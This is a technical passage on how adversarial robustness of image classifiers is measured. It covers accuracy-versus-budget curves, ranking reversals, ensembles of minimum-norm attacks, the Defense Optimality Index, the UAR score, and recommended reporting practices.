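At an attack budget of 4/255, A has 100% accuracy and B has 60%. At 8/255, A has 0% and B still has 60%.

A benchmark at 4/255 would favour A, because the training objective gains little from pushing errors far beyond the training budget. Developers who know the benchmark's budget can also try several training budgets and keep the one that scores best. Addepalli and colleagues' PGD-trained networks showed the same effect. The network trained at 8/255 did slightly better than the one trained at 16/255 at the smaller attack budget, and much worse at the larger one.

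This matters because the standard leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), uses one budget per norm. It evaluates more than 120 models with AutoAttack, and its budget for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

### Crossings in published tests

Risse and colleagues attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three budgets. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

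| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Minimising a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255 and worst at 8/255. At 8/255, it trails the last method by one point, which is too little to mean much, but it trails the provable method by a substantial 19 points.

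Testing at a few more budgets can still miss places where the curves cross. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. In their construction, as the budget grows, attacks succeed on more examples for one classifier and then the other, each time enough to reverse the ranking. Real curves are unlikely to cross that often, but 12 of the 22 conference papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues surveyed reported only one budget.

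A crossing matters less when one defence falls behind at a budget where no classifier can be perfectly robust. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES beat PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15, or about 38/255. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes differed by 0.27 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With a budget of 0.135, an attacker can turn both into the same halfway picture, so no classifier can be robust on both. Perfect robustness is therefore already impossible at 0.15, where TRADES lost. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the closest pair differed by only 0.07, so the same conflict begins at about 9/255.

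### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve at once. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis and colleagues, July 2026) used such attacks on 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. It covered the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ (the sum of the sizes of all changes) and $\ell_0$ (the number of changes) norms.

Different attacks work best on different pictures, so they keep the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds. Running every attack in full takes too much computation, so they build ensembles with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture:

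1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way to spend more queries, such as adding an attack, running one for longer, restarting it or aiming it at a particular wrong class.
3. Choose the option that lowers the robustness curves most per extra query, averaged over 17 of the defences.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or nothing helps.

A "query" here means one forward or one backward pass through the network. One gradient step typically uses two, so 12,000 queries allow about 6,000 steps. A black-box attacker can't run backward passes, so these query limits are not comparable with those for Square Attack or RayS.

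Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on the other 13 defences. They measured how close the ensemble's curve, with 12,000 queries, and AutoAttack's curve came to the lowest curve from all the minimum-norm attacks. The ensemble's was at least as close as AutoAttack's on all 13 defences under $\ell_1$, 12 under $\ell_2$ and 10 under $\ell_\infty$. This comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoAttack, because they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines, which overestimate accuracy where it falls quickly and then levels off.

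For a single score at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, AutoAttack is still slightly better. The 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 defences, and accuracy under the ensemble was 0.2 points higher on average. The ensembles also contain only gradient attacks, so they are more exposed to gradient masking than AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack.

### How much the rankings move

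Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

These changes in rank may matter less than they seem to, because a small difference in accuracy can change a ranking. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, only nine of the 1,000 test images separate the top three models. Under $\ell_\infty$, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reversed above the usual budget. If that count is right, most of the $\ell_\infty$ reordering happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy has more influence.

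### The area under the curve

One way to compare crossing curves is by the area under each. A picture counts as correct until the budget reaches its smallest fooling perturbation, so it contributes exactly that distance to the total. If $\hat r_i$ is the smallest successful perturbation found for picture $i$, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is at least as large as all of them, then

$$\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\hat A(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat r_i.$$

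The area is therefore the average distance to an error, where pictures the model already gets wrong count as zero. In the example, the area is 6.4 for network A and 7.2 for network B.

Scionis and colleagues turn the area into a Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each picture, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances define an imaginary best model, whose curve they call the defence frontier. The index is

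$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}.$$

The frontier's area in the example is 8.8, so A scores $6.4/8.8$, or 73%, and B scores 82%.

The index removes the need to choose one budget, but it depends on three other choices. The choice of models matters least. Suppose a third network misclassifies every picture except picture 1, where fooling it takes a perturbation of 30/255. The frontier's area rises to 13.8, and the scores of A and B drop to 46% and 52%. Their order stays the same because both areas are divided by the same number.

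The range of budgets can change which defence ranks higher. If the tester stops at 8/255, the areas under the curves are 6.4 for A and 5.4 for B, so A ranks higher. B ranks higher over the full range because it still classifies some pictures correctly beyond 8/255. The full range gives every budget equal weight, including budgets that a real attacker may never have and budgets large enough to change what a picture shows.

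The choice of attacks can also change how the defences rank, because the measured distance to the nearest error is too large whenever the attacks miss a closer one. Raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 changed the CIFAR-10 scores under $\ell_\infty$ by at most 0.2 points. This is reassuring, except for networks that mask their gradients.

The same caution applies to a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues suggest, which is to reject a new defence without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve. But the older curve is also an upper bound on robustness, and a different attack might lower it.

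### What the index changes in practice

Comparing defences at a single budget can miss differences between them, as it does for two CIFAR-10 networks. At 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues' network had 51.2% accuracy against the 12,000-query ensemble, and an ordinary $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 51.5%. But Addepalli and colleagues' network had an index score of 69.3%, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary one. Their method was designed for budgets up to 16/255, so their network's extra area probably comes from budgets above 8/255.

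The scores also suggest that there are more crossings than the one Scionis and colleagues observed. The ImageNet model I3 has the highest accuracy at 4/255, at 54.1%, but only the fourth-highest index. A curve that is higher everywhere has a larger area, so the curves of the three models with higher indices must each cross I3's. At least one of these crossings is probably above 4/255, because I3's curve evidently drops steeply after that point. In the one reversal that Scionis and colleagues report, I3 falls behind a model that it led by almost nine points at 4/255.

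An index for one norm is a poor guide to robustness under the others. The same developers trained two ResNet-18s in the pool, one against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the other against $\ell_2$ attacks.

| Training norm | DOI, $\ell_0$ | DOI, $\ell_1$ | DOI, $\ell_2$ | DOI, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 23.5% | 24.2% | 56.4% | 70.7% |
| $\ell_2$ | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |

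The $\ell_2$-trained network is well ahead in three of the four norms but would lose on an $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard.

### A common scale for different kinds of attack

Areas under robustness curves are harder to compare when the attacks have different units. An attacker might add artificial fog to a picture or change the data inside a JPEG file, and a fog budget of 512 has no obvious equivalent in pixel values. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) address this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* by comparing each model under a given attack with networks trained against that attack.

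For an attack $a$, they choose six budgets $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_6$. At each one, they find the best accuracy among networks trained against that attack, allowing the training budget to differ from the attack budget. They call this the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). The unforeseen attack robustness score (UAR) of a model is

$$\text{UAR}_a=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}_a(\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}_a(\epsilon_k)},$$

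where $\text{Acc}_a(\epsilon_k)$ is the model's own accuracy under the attack. The next table uses their ATA values for 100 ImageNet classes, along with made-up accuracies for one model.

| | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | $\epsilon_3$ | $\epsilon_4$ | $\epsilon_5$ | $\epsilon_6$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG attack, ATA | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| JPEG attack, example model | 82 | 78 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 250 |
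| Fog attack, ATA | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |
| Fog attack, example model | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 12 | 8 | 250 |

The model's average accuracy is 41.7% under both attacks, but it scores $100 \times 250/356.2$, or 70, against JPEG and 56 against fog. Networks trained against fog keep far more accuracy at these budgets than networks trained against JPEG, so 41.7% is a worse result against fog.

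Adding the accuracies before dividing keeps the score stable. At the largest JPEG budget, a model with 3% accuracy would score 273 on that budget alone, because the ATA is only 1.1%. In the combined score, that 3% adds less than one point.

According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means that the model does about as well as a defence designed with knowledge of the attack. A better network could score above 100, since the ATA comes from one architecture. The choice of budgets still matters, because Kang and colleagues show that an $\ell_2$-trained network seems to resist an image-warping attack at small budgets but fails at large ones. They therefore calibrate the range, from budgets that barely lower the ATA to budgets that either push it below 25% or make the images confusing to people.

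They used the score to compare $\ell_\infty$ training budgets. The last column averages the scores for six attacks not used in training.

| $\ell_\infty$ training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR, $\ell_\infty$ | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
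| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A tester who looked only at $\ell_\infty$ attacks would choose a training budget of 16/255, even after averaging over six attack budgets. Against the other attacks, training at 4/255 or 8/255 works better. The best $\ell_2$-trained network does better still, with a mean score of 50.7.

Dividing by the ATA doesn't correct for a failed attack. All of these attacks use gradients, so a model with masked gradients would get an inflated score.

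A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the score with average accuracy over eight attacks, using one budget for each. This is easier to compute, but the result again depends on the choice of a single budget and no longer includes a comparison with trained networks.

Any average can also hide a very poor result on one attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks and found that no defence beat random guessing in the worst case.

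### What a report should state

Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, clean accuracy, a curve of accuracy against budget and every attack setting. Dong and colleagues add a curve of accuracy against the number of steps or queries. Given how much the training settings matter too, a report should include at least the following:

- The training budget and norm, whether the budget varied, the training attack's loss, steps and step size, the share of clean pictures, and whether the results come from the best or the last checkpoint.
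- The attack norm and the reason for the chosen budgets, with clean accuracy and results on both sides of the training budget. The curve should continue until accuracy reaches zero.
- The loss, steps, step size and restarts of each gradient attack, and the query limit of each query attack. If "queries" include backward passes, the report should say so.
- The accuracy after doubling the steps or queries, and the accuracy when a picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.
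- The number of test pictures and training runs, since many of the differences between defences are only a point or two.

Publishing the smallest successful perturbation found for each image would also help. Readers could then calculate the accuracy at any budget and the area under the curve over any range of budgets, and later testers with a better attack could replace the distances that were too large.
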